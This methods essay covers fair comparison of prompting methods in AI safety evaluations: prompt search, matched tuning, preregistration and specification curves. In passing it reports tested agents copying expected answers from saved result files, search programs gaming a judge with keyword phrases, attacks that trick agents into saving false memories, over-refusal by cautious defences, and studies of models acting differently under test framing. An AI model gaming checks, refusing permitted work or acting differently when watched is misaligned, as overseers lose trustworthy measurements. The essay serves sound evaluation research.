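*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) ranked five anonymised models from 2024 on eight datasets, first with one shared prompt and then with prompts that a search program had improved for each model. The two rankings were only weakly related, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, which means that roughly four of the ten pairs of models changed order. Tau ranged from −0.40 to 0.95 across the datasets. On school mathematics, an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced a closed model in first place when the improved prompts were used.

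Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search once and used GPT-4o to criticise the prompts in all of them. On OpenbookQA, a science quiz, search barely improved the already high scores, yet tau was −0.11. When scores are that close, tiny changes can reorder the models. The study is therefore good evidence that a ranking under one shared prompt can mislead, but weaker evidence that the ranking after search is correct.

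The rankings also reversed in the chess study. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind two other models, Luna and Muse, and finished ahead of both because it gained more from the search. These studies compared models, but the ranking of two safety methods could reverse in the same way.

Running a prompt search for only one side of a comparison creates the unequal effort that search is meant to remove. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect false citations, used GEPA to optimize the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared it with stronger models that used the default prompt. Haiku improved but still did worse than the stronger models. That conclusion holds despite the unequal effort, because the extra work favored Haiku.

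### How much search adds

The gain depends heavily on the program and its budget. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six programs on five models and seven tests, with three runs each. Every search started from the seed prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and could score at most 250 answers. The table gives the average test score, how often the program returned the seed unchanged, and how often a changed prompt scored more than a point below the seed.

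| Program | Test score | Returned the seed | Changed prompts that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | 59.0 | – | – |
| GrIPS | 59.8 | 16% | 22% |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 86% | 7% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 0% | 27% |
| aPSF | 61.2 | 0% | 30% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 24% | 15% |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 13% | 13% |

GEPA did badly because its first step, the initial scoring, can use up the whole budget. In a further test on one model, it scored about 60 with any budget up to 300 answers and 64.3 with 350, which was enough for the initial scoring on most of the tests. A team that gave GEPA 250 answers per condition would mostly be comparing its own two seed prompts.

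BudgetAPO is the paper's own program, and the size of its lead depends partly on a setting. On Gemma-4-31B it scored 71.6 with the default value, the best of the four tried, and 69.2 to 70.3 with the others. The best rival scored 68.9. Researchers' choices can therefore affect comparisons of search programs, as they can comparisons of safety methods.

#### Starting from a better prompt

All those gains are measured from a seed that contains no information about the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) first ran a pilot from a hand-tuned seed, and neither GEPA nor SkillOpt, a program that writes a document of advice for the model, improved on it. For the main study they switched to one-line seeds to leave more room for improvement, and added a hand-written prompt for comparison.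 The table gives the percentage of correct answers in mathematics and, for HotpotQA, a score out of 100 for how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Prompt | DeepSeek, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics | DeepSeek, HotpotQA | Qwen, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 85.2 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| GEPA | 90.8 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| SkillOpt | 85.6 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 78.9 |
| Hand-written | 87.2 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

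GEPA clearly helped in mathematics, where it beat the hand-written prompt by 3.6 points on both models. The comparison isn't quite even, because the hand-written prompt was tested as written, while GEPA scored more than 400 answers to develop its prompt. On HotpotQA, no prompt beat the single-line one. Early search programs also often did worse than people. In *Revisiting Automated Prompting* (2023), manual prompts did best in 13 of 24 set-ups.

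Part of the gain in mathematics came from learning which answer formats the scoring program accepts. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to output only the boxed answer, prefer exact values to decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. A more complete seed prompt could have included all of these instructions. The gain for Qwen looks more like an improvement in the mathematics itself.

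The scores a program uses to select prompts can be misleading. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection items but lost 3.2 on the final test. Luck may not fully explain this gap. SkillOpt's starting document scored only 62.0 on the selection items, while the one-line prompt scored 82.2 on the test, a difference too large for chance. SkillOpt may therefore have run the model differently during the search, and some of its gain may have been recovery from a poor start.

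#### When there is little to find

A search can succeed only if the prompts really differ in how they affect scores. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 16 system prompts and collected 128 answers to each question under each prompt. They then separated chance variation between answers from real differences between prompts, much as the imaginary team's pilot does. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the real differences were larger than chance variation, and search raised scores. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, chance variation was larger, and neither their own search method nor GEPA helped. Different AIME problems also favoured different prompts, so averaging over more problems shrank the real differences between prompts.

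The team can therefore use the pilot to predict which condition the search will help more, since it will probably be the one with the wider prompt spread. The team should report scores from before and after the search so that readers can see how much each condition gained.

#### Two runs can disagree

Search programs make random choices, so a second run can return a different prompt. In *SEPO*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave several programs the same budget of 2,000 scored answers. On a word-sorting task with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the programs, GEPA, averaged 39.3 percent, with a spread of 18.3 points between runs. Its spread was 1.3 points on a programming test and averaged 4.3 over all 14 tasks. A team that ran one search per condition could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method.

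### The choices that remain

A person has to pick the search program, and a more elaborate one isn't always better. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a program that shows the proposer a few random examples, asks for a prompt, scores it and keeps the best so far. It never reads failures or revises a prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, it matched GEPA's average over six tests with 55 percent fewer evaluations. Results on individual tests differed. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA, while the simple program did better on others, including a privacy task. Chen reports a single run, and gave the simple program a much larger budget on one test after a small budget had produced a weak result. The simple program is still a reasonable default because it leaves the team fewer settings to choose.

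Programs also tend to make certain kinds of edit, which may suit one condition better than another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed nearly 20,000 edits by three programs. In the main analysis, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points on tasks that need several steps in order, but a small loss on common-sense questions. Only two of the 60 associations they tested survived a correction for multiple tests, and the programs had not made the edits at random, so these results are a reason for caution rather than a guide to which edits work. Telling the model to monitor its reasoning might improve a plain instruction a good deal but add nothing to self-critique, which already includes that step.

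Written feedback can also give one condition information that the other lacks, because GEPA's rewriting model can use comments as well as scores. If the grader explains why a self-critique answer was sycophantic but returns only a number for the plain instruction, the comparison repeats the missing-instruction problem from the dispute over self-correction. Feedback should therefore have the same form and level of detail for both conditions.

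#### More text to edit

A method with three prompts gives a program more places to find an improvement, but leaves fewer revisions for each prompt. If GEPA makes 12 revisions, the plain instruction receives all 12, while each of self-critique's three prompts receives four. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

*Geist in the Machine* (2026) shows that giving two sets of prompts equal automated tuning can widen the gap between them. It compared ordinary tutoring prompts with prompts that told the tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous person, and tuning improved the autonomy prompts more. The paper argues that if the autonomy prompts were merely better written, tuning should have narrowed the gap. The result may therefore reflect more than writing quality, but the program may also have found more to improve in one text than in the other. Starting both conditions from several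 seeds would help separate these explanations.

A search can also make a baseline worse without any obvious sign in the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for text that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score. The resulting prompt still stated the task and answer format correctly, but included trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving an answer. Few teams would do this on purpose, but a reader can't tell whether a baseline prompt is good just by reading it, and needs to see how it scores against the seed.

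### When the search exploits the score

A program optimises prompts for whatever the score rewards. If the score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the best possible prompt tells the model to refuse everything. Existing defences show a milder form of this problem. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that very cautious defences often had high rates of full or partial refusal on safe requests.

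Including both goals in the score can prevent this. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied attacks that trick an AI agent into saving false memories. The researchers used GEPA to write a safety instruction and scored each version on attacks and on ordinary requests to save something. With the final instruction, both models tested still saved everything they should, but attacks succeeded in 1 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 38 percent on Kimi-K2.5, even though Kimi-K2.5 was one of the two models in the search. A good result with a searched safety prompt on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well the prompt will work on another.

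An automated search may also fail to account for any quality that its score leaves out. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), searches that scored prompts only on accuracy tended not to account for stability, meaning whether answers stayed the same when someone reworded the prompt. Searches that scored both tended to improve both.

#### Learning the judge's taste

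A joint score doesn't help if the search finds a weakness in the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that found which keywords a judge model rewarded. The program then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a block of stock phrases full of those keywords. The score rose, but the explanations were no better. In a safety comparison, a program might learn that the judge rewards the phrase "to be honest with you" and have the model open every flattering answer with it.

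Tuning the judge more carefully on a small sample won't necessarily prevent this. In the same study, a judge prompt agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 code repositories used to tune it, but 51.9 percent of the time on all 54. The researchers also found that the agents being tested opened saved result files and copied the expected answers, so the final test items should be stored where the search can't access them.

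Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that evidence of quality has to come from something other than the score the program optimised. The team needs a different judge as well as new test items, because the stock phrases would raise the same judge's scores on new items too.

### Searched prompts against training and steering

Search can also provide a stronger baseline for methods that change the model. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on PUPA, a task in which a model gets help from an outside model while protecting the user's private information. With Qwen3-8B, the original prompt scored 80.8, reinforcement learning 86.7 and GEPA's prompt 91.9. GEPA used 2,426 evaluations and reinforcement learning used 24,000. Comparing the trained model only with the original prompt would have shown a 6-point gain for training. On competition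 mathematics, however, reinforcement learning beat GEPA by 38 percent to 32.

Direct comparisons of this kind are still scarce for sycophancy, jailbreaks and other standard safety problems. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares fine-tuning with two kinds of steering for sycophancy and hallucination, at steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. That design suits a study of steering's side effects, but it cannot show whether steering is worth using, because none of the three conditions is a prompt. A fair comparison would also need to give prompting as many attempts as there were steering strengths.

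### A protocol for two conditions

The imaginary team could compare self-critique with the plain instruction as follows:

1. It prepares two starting points for each condition. The minimal one is "Give the user an honest assessment", and self-critique adds only "Criticise the draft" and "Rewrite the draft". The other is the best prompt that a person has written for each condition, with the same list of requirements in both.
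2. It collects 600 items: 100 for feedback, 100 for selection and 400 for the final test. The user is wrong in half of each set.
3. It fixes one search program, one proposer model and one form of feedback for both conditions.
4. It allows each search to score 1,500 answers. With GEPA, scoring the seed takes 100 of these and a promising new prompt takes about 110, so the budget covers at least 12 new prompts.
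5. It runs five searches per condition from each starting point. That makes 20 searches and 30,000 scored answers.
6. It tests all 20 returned prompts and the four starting prompts on the final test set. Searches that returned the seed count like any others.
7. A second judge model, from another developer and with an independently written judge prompt, grades the same final answers. The search never uses this judge.

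Each self-critique answer takes three model calls, so its searches will cost about three times as much. The team should report that.

An answer scores 1 if it is both free of sycophancy and useful to the user, and 0 otherwise. Contradicting a user who is right is not useful. The table shows why the usefulness requirement matters.

| What the model does | Score for avoiding sycophancy alone | Joint score |
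|---|---|---|
| Refuses to assess anything | 100 | 0 |
| Contradicts every user | 100 | 50 |
| Agrees with every user | 50 | 50 |
| Gives a correct, useful verdict to 90 percent of users and agrees with the other wrong ones | 95 | 90 |

A search using the first score would rank both of the top two rows above the last one. The team should also report the two parts of the joint score separately on the final test, since a method can gain on one and lose on the other.

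The second judge is most informative when it also grades the starting prompts. Suppose self-critique leads by 3 points under both judges before the search, and by 6 points under the first judge and 2 under the second afterwards. The judges agreed until the program began to optimise for the first one, so the extra lead probably comes from prompts fitted to that judge's scoring. If the judges had already disagreed before the search, they may use different definitions of sycophancy. In either case, someone should read a sample of the answers and the returned prompts, looking for stock phrases or details copied from development items.

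The team then averages all five runs per condition and doesn't pick the best one. The average estimates how well a method does if someone searches with this budget and deploys the result. Suppose the searches from the minimal seeds give these final test scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 80 | 84 | 82 | 77 | 83 | 81.2 |
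| Self-critique | 86 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 83 | 84.0 |

Self-critique leads by 2.8 points on average. With one search per condition, the team could have reported anything from an 11-point win to a 5-point loss. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −2 to 7 points, and it doesn't account for the choice of test items. Five runs are enough to show how unstable the search is, but not which method is better. With this much variation, the team would need about 20 runs per condition to narrow the interval to 2 points on either side.

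## Committing to prompts in advance, or running all the defensible ones

Even with a fair search protocol, the imaginary team could change its choices after seeing the scores. It could drop the self-critique run that scored 79, treat the second judge as the main one, or keep adding runs until the lead looks convincing. It could defend any of these changes. A *preregistration* is a dated, public commitment to the prompts, data and analysis, made before seeing the results. It doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets readers see them. The main alternative is to run every defensible combination of choices and publish all the results. A team can also do both.

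### What the plan has to fix

A team can't register its final prompts before it has written them. Statistical models also change during development, so *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes two dated entries. Before training, researchers register the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before testing, they register the finished model, any changes to the first entry, and whether they have already accessed the test data. For prompts, the first entry can fix the rule for producing them, and the second can fix their exact text.

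Here is a short specimen for the sycophancy comparison:

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Primary contrast | Share of answers that are both useful and free of sycophancy: self-critique minus plain instruction |
| Rule for prompts | Both conditions start from one list of requirements. Each gets 12 versions, scored on the same 200 development items. The best score wins, and the earlier version wins a tie |
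| Exact prompts | Full text of both, in a second entry before the final test |
| Model | One named version, with its settings and dates of access. If the provider withdraws it, the provider's next general-purpose model replaces it and both conditions repeat the tuning |
| Test items | 1,000 unseen items in a named file, with the user wrong in half |
| Judge | One named version with its full prompt. Scores from a second judge are secondary |
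| Exclusions | None. Refusals, and answers that the judge cannot grade after one retry, score 0 |
| Stopping rule | One run over all 1,000 items. After a technical fault, both conditions repeat the affected items |
| Conclusion | "Self-critique did better" only if the whole 95% interval lies above zero |
| Already seen | 15 critique prompts and 4 plain instructions, tried in a pilot |

The team can calculate how many test items, *N*, it needs. Suppose the two conditions score differently on 20 percent of the items. The standard error of the lead is then about √(0.2/*N*). For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points, the lead has to be 2.8 standard errors, so *N* = 0.2 × (2.8/0.04)² = 980. With 200 items, the team could reliably detect only leads of about 9 points or more.

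The last field follows Vaccaro's template, in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A team may register a prompt because it already did best in earlier tests. In the specimen, self-critique had also gone through 11 more drafts than the plain instruction before tuning began, and readers can take that into account.

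Exclusions can favour one method. If self-critique breaks the answer format more often, dropping unreadable answers hides some of its failures. In its guidelines for bringing out a model's full abilities, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that evaluators may repair "spurious" failures at test time but should work on real ones only with development items. In the imaginary comparison, a crashed server would be a spurious failure, while a critique so long that it leaves no room for the rewrite would be a real one.

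### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

In a trial with human participants, the data don't exist when researchers register the plan. With a language model that is already available, a team could secretly run the whole experiment first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent this:

1. The researchers settle their procedure on current models.
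2. They register it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model.

An outsider should be able to apply the eligibility rule to any new model release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a maximum share of invalid outputs, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears.

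They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of consecutive days from food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

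The researchers ran 11 configurations, which varied the wording, examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as hacked if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews "AI", or chose the second day in at least 53 percent of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration produced a hacked result on the next model released. The last row of the table comes from counting all the valid results they report.

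| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked results | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked: not hacked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Carried over to the next model | 26% | 27% |
| Share of all valid results that were hacked | 12% | 24% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had produced hacked results on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok. Across all the data, the protocol still blocked at least 60 percent of hacks when the researcher chose the most promising configuration, and at least half when all the models came from one company. It also didn't seem to hide real effects. When they built diary samples with a true difference, testing on the next model detected it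 about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The last two rows of the table make the result less impressive. A hacked diary configuration succeeded on the next model 27 percent of the time, hardly more often than diary configurations in general (24 percent). A model that guessed at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach the 53 percent threshold about 31 percent of the time. Only two of the 44 hacked results reached 59 percent, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Most of the diary hacks were therefore probably luck, and testing the same model on new items might have exposed many of them. The peer-review hacks carried over to the next model at about twice the base rate, so some of those configurations probably did bias more than one model.

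Using a new model still helps, because nobody can try prompts on it before committing to them. Waiting for the model without committing to prompts wouldn't be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that produced a hacked result, and a researcher free to search could have found it.

#### What carries over to safety comparisons

Both annotation tasks used the model as a measuring instrument, and every effect was false. In a safety comparison, the model itself is under study, and a prompt may really help one model but not the next, as with some of Khan and colleagues' debate prompts. If self-critique's lead disappears on the next model, the original lead may have been luck or a real benefit specific to the old model. It may also be that the new model is rarely sycophantic, so neither method has much left to improve.

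Unequal prompt work is a bigger problem, because its effects can carry over to the new model. In the earlier example, self-critique got 20 attempts and the baseline got one, which left self-critique 6.1 points ahead even on fresh items. Let ρ be the correlation between the prompts' effects on the old model and on the new one. If the effects are normally distributed with the same spread on both models, the expected lead on the new model is 6.1ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the expected lead is still about 3 points, even though the methods are equally good and the team followed its registered plan.

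The protocol therefore helps guard against luck and tricks that work on only one model, but it can't replace a matched tuning budget. Steering and fine-tuning also need an extra step. A steering vector made for one model generally won't fit another, so the team would have to register the procedure for making the vector and choosing its strength, then repeat that procedure on the new model. The team should also retune the prompts it compares with steering.

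### Preregistration in AI research so far

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, propose preregistering tests of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, a common worry about safety benchmarks. Under their protocol, researchers draw 480 items from public benchmarks before rewriting any of them, with 120 each of openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, borderline cases and harmless controls. Each item gets two paraphrases, and each paraphrase gets three introductions, which present the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a live user's message, or as a standalone request. The researchers also fix the outcomes, hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

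Sampling items before rewriting them removes a choice that is hard to detect afterwards. Someone who rewrites first can drop items that are awkward to rephrase, and may be quicker to judge an item awkward if it goes against the hypothesis. The imaginary team should likewise draw its final test items before anyone writes a critique prompt.

So far, Burnat and Davidson have run only a pilot with 20 items. One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused 11.8 points more often with the evaluation introduction than with the neutral one. The evaluation introduction's effect on harmful compliance differed significantly between OLMo and three of the four other instruction-tuned models. When a second judge graded the same answers, only one of those differences remained significant. Burnat and Davidson think the first judge measured whether the model helped with the harmful task, and the second measured whether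 the text contained unsafe material. Registering either judge would stop a team from choosing between them after seeing the results, but it wouldn't show which one measures the right thing.

The pilot suggests that one of the main comparisons needs about 884 items, but Burnat and Davidson plan to use 480. They intend either to add items or to treat that comparison's result as merely suggestive, and they haven't committed to either option. They should choose one in advance, because someone who has seen the first 480 results could pick whichever option suits the hypothesis.

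Machine learning has also tried registered reports, where reviewers accept or reject a study before it has any results. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, hosted *The pre-registration workshop* in 2021, after a pilot there in 2020 and a small trial in computer vision in 2019. The proceedings of the *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* include a study of adversarial robustness, how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Preregistered comparisons of safety methods still seem rare.

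Several newer protocols cover parts of the process. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) asks the institute's researchers to set a suitable baseline, name the type of analysis, run a pilot, avoid data leakage and report negative results to colleagues. Its published summary doesn't list preregistration. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to register a plan, which they may revise if they document and justify the changes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, asks whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the developers finished building an evaluation.

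### Objections to preregistering prompts

Prompt work is exploratory, since nobody can write a good critique prompt without first reading some critiques. The two-entry plan allows for this because the team registers its final prompts only after development. Vaccaro's template also permits decisions that depend on a pilot, as long as the team registers the rule first. For instance, the team could register that it will switch to a harder set of items if the plain instruction scores above 90 percent. Researchers who are only looking for interesting behaviour don't need a plan, but they should label the results as exploratory and test them again on new data.

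Models also change quickly, so a plan may name one that has since been retired. A replacement rule like the one in the specimen handles this. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes instead that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary.

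The objection that people write vague plans or ignore them has better evidence. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their protocol to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several listed options they might try instead of committing to one. The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was disappointing. Half described going back to the test data, although they had just heard why they shouldn't. The exercise left out the question about baselines, so it doesn't test the part of the plan that matters most when comparing methods.

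Shorter preregistrations may help. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that they should contain only what helps a reader tell planned analyses from later ones. Registries can also make it harder to file ten plans and cite the one that worked. AsPredicted, for example, flags and blocks near-duplicates, according to Thomas and colleagues. But these measures don't stop someone determined to cheat. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the study with Hofman, Hullman calls the protocol "still an honor system" and warns against treating registration as a mark of good science.

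Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in other fields report smaller effects and more null results. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

A team can preregister a weak baseline, and I expect this to be the most damaging objection for a comparison of methods. The team could register "don't be sycophantic" as the baseline for a critique prompt with ten demonstrations, follow the plan perfectly and report a large lead for the critique prompt. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz describes a similar problem across whole fields. Researchers have an incentive to publish novel results, and results often depend on small details of design, so researchers can choose an unusual design before they register it. The field then ends up with well-run,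 preregistered studies that contradict each other.

Preregistration puts the baseline on record before the results are in, so critics can object while the team can still change it. This works only if someone reads the plan. Reviewers of a registered report have to read it. A team without reviewers can ask a colleague who doubts self-critique to approve the baseline before the final test.

### Running every defensible prompt

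A registered pair of prompts is still somewhat arbitrary. The team can instead build a *specification curve*, which shows the result under every defensible combination of choices. The upper panel usually shows the estimates from lowest to highest, and a grid below shows which choices produced each one.

Suppose the team has two plain instructions (one line, or the full list of requirements), three critique prompts (A, B and C) and two judge prompts (one overall verdict, or a verdict on each claim). That makes 12 combinations, here with invented leads for self-critique:

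| Lead in points | Plain instruction | Critique prompt | Judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Full list | C | Each claim |
| −1 | Full list | B | Each claim |
| −1 | Full list | C | Overall |
| 0 | Full list | B | Overall |
| 1 | Full list | A | Each claim |
| 3 | One line | C | Each claim |
| 4 | One line | C | Overall |
| 4 | Full list | A | Overall |
| 5 | One line | B | Each claim |
| 7 | One line | A | Each claim |
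| 8 | One line | B | Overall |
| 9 | One line | A | Overall |

Self-critique leads in eight of the 12 rows, with an average lead of 3 points, but the lead depends on the baseline. Self-critique always beats the one-line instruction, by 6 points on average, while its average lead over the full list is zero.

The team can measure how much each choice matters with η², the share of the variation in leads associated with that choice. The squared distances of the 12 leads from their average add up to 164. The average lead is 3 points above the overall average with one plain instruction and 3 points below it with the other, so the choice of plain instruction accounts for 12 × 3² = 108 of the 164, or 66 percent. The choice of critique prompt accounts for 25 percent and the choice of judge prompt for 7 percent.

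The 12 leads share test items and many of the same answers, so they aren't independent experiments. To test whether the average could be due to chance, the team can list all 12 leads for each test item, flip the signs of the whole list for about half the items, chosen at random, and recompute the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows what averages would be likely if self-critique made no difference under any combination. Flipping the whole list at once preserves the overlap between combinations.

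#### Specification curves from real studies

Vaccaro ran 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices in a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the combination. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

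A single choice won't always explain as much as it does in the invented example. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare in 4,392 ways. No single choice separated positive from negative results, because the sign depended on combinations of choices. Varying one prompt at a time could miss this.

Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at ICML in 2026. They studied language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, using three questions from a 2024 American election survey. Their analysis covered a grid of 2,592 cells across six models, and 600 specifications on the three questions. The choices they varied included the persona, the framing of the question, the temperature and the number of demonstrations.

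On the three questions, the difference between simulated supporters of the two parties had the same direction in 95, 95 and 83 percent of cases. Framing had the largest effect on gun control, with an η² of 0.160 against 0.065 for the choice of model, but the choice of model had the largest effect on the other two questions. So the team can't assume that a choice with little effect on business advice will have little effect on medical advice.

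The same study also shows that a result can be stable and still wrong. On the well-posed questions, the direction of the gap between the parties hardly depended on the prompt, but the gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large in the models' answers as in the real survey. Similarly, self-critique could win under every judge prompt because they all reward long answers.

#### Prompts as a random factor

The specification curve describes the prompts that the team ran. To draw a conclusion about other prompts of the same kind, the team has to treat its prompts as a sample, just as it treats its test items. Suppose both conditions use the same system prompt, and the team tries *P* wordings of it. The lead under wording *p* is

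*L*ₚ = β + *v*ₚ + *e*ₚ,

where β is the average lead over all such wordings, *v*ₚ is how much wording *p* changes the lead, and *e*ₚ is noise. The *v*ₚ are the method-by-prompt interaction. If they are all zero, the wording doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose eight wordings on the same 200 items give leads of 11, 10, 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 and −2 points. Their average is 5 and their variance is 20. The team estimates the noise with the steps from the pilot, but enters the difference between the two conditions' scores for each item and wording. If the leftover variance is 0.16 per item, each lead has a noise variance of 8 squared points. Without an interaction, the variance of the leads would be about the same as the noise variance. Here it is 20/8 = 2.5 times as large, and a ratio at least that large would occur by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. The interaction therefore looks real,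 with a standard deviation of about √(20 − 8) = 3.5 points.

The 95% interval for the average lead is much wider if the team wants to generalize beyond these eight wordings. If it cares only about these eight, the standard error is √(8/8) = 1 point and the interval runs from about 3 to 7. For wordings in general, the standard error is √(20/8) = 1.6 points and the interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7. Neither interval accounts for the choice of test items, which are the same for all eight wordings. A mixed-effects model fitted to the individual answers, with random effects for prompts and for items, can include both sources of error.

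Mixed-effects models need enough prompts and items to estimate how much each varies. For the main analysis of the 20-item pilot, Burnat and Davidson instead chose a regression whose standard errors allow for repeated answers to the same item. They plan to add a mixed-effects model at 480 items. With eight wordings, the team should report the lead under each one beside the interval.

When each condition has its own prompts, the team can pair every plain instruction with every critique prompt, but because the pairs reuse the same prompts, they add less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. With ten prompts per condition and a standard deviation of 4 points across the prompts in each, the standard error of the average lead is √(16/10 + 16/10) = 1.8 points, ignoring item noise. Treating the 100 pairs as independent would understate it as 0.6 points.

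#### Who decides which prompts are defensible

A specification curve replaces the choice of one prompt with the choice of which prompts to include. Thomas and colleagues make this criticism of robustness checks in general, because researchers choose which checks to run and report. Stable results across a hand-picked set of prompts don't limit how large the error could be across all the prompts the researchers could have used.

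In the invented curve, a team that considered only one-line instructions defensible would report that self-critique won in all six combinations. Less obviously, the average also depends on how many prompts of each kind are on the list. If the team added two more one-line instructions that behaved like the first, the average lead would rise from 3 points to 4.5, even though the methods had not changed.

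Vaccaro suggests preregistering the whole set of combinations and the rule for summarising them. The team could register what a prompt must contain, have people or models outside the team write the candidates, and let a sceptic add prompts to either side before the first run. It should also report the average lead separately for each kind of plain instruction. In the example, those averages stay at 6 and 0 no matter how many one-line versions the team adds.

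## Judging a published comparison

Most readers see only the finished comparison. The paper reports a gap between two scores, perhaps with one prompt per condition, and rarely includes a log of what the team tried. Readers can still judge such a paper better if they know what happened to similar claims when someone repeated the comparison with equal care for both methods. Machine learning has many such repeats, and the older ones don't involve prompts.

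### Three older disputes about tuning

In these disputes, researchers were free to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training a model, such as the size of each learning step. Like prompts, hyperparameters can greatly change a score, and researchers can put more work into tuning them for one method than for another.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested the LSTM, a language model design from 1997, against two designs that had beaten it in published results. These were the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search. They gave all three the same size limit and tuned them with the same program over thousands of trials. The table gives each design's perplexity on a standard test. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each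 step, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result, similar size | After equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| Design found by search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first because it gained the most from tuning. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they say is nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They can't rule out that their set-up happened to suit LSTMs, and they added some newer components to the LSTM. But another team working at the same time got an LSTM of the same size down to 57.3, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory.

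The second dispute was about generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 random settings for each of seven versions on four sets of images. They then retrained each version 50 times with its best settings and averaged the results, which removes much of the winner's curse. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a "bad" version with a lot of tuning could beat a "good" one with little.

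Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any GAN version consistently beat one from the original GAN paper. WGAN did have a better average than that original version on all four image datasets, although its lead on one was only 0.1, compared with a spread between runs of about 0.5. Equal tuning greatly weakened the case for the newer versions but didn't show that they all performed equally well.

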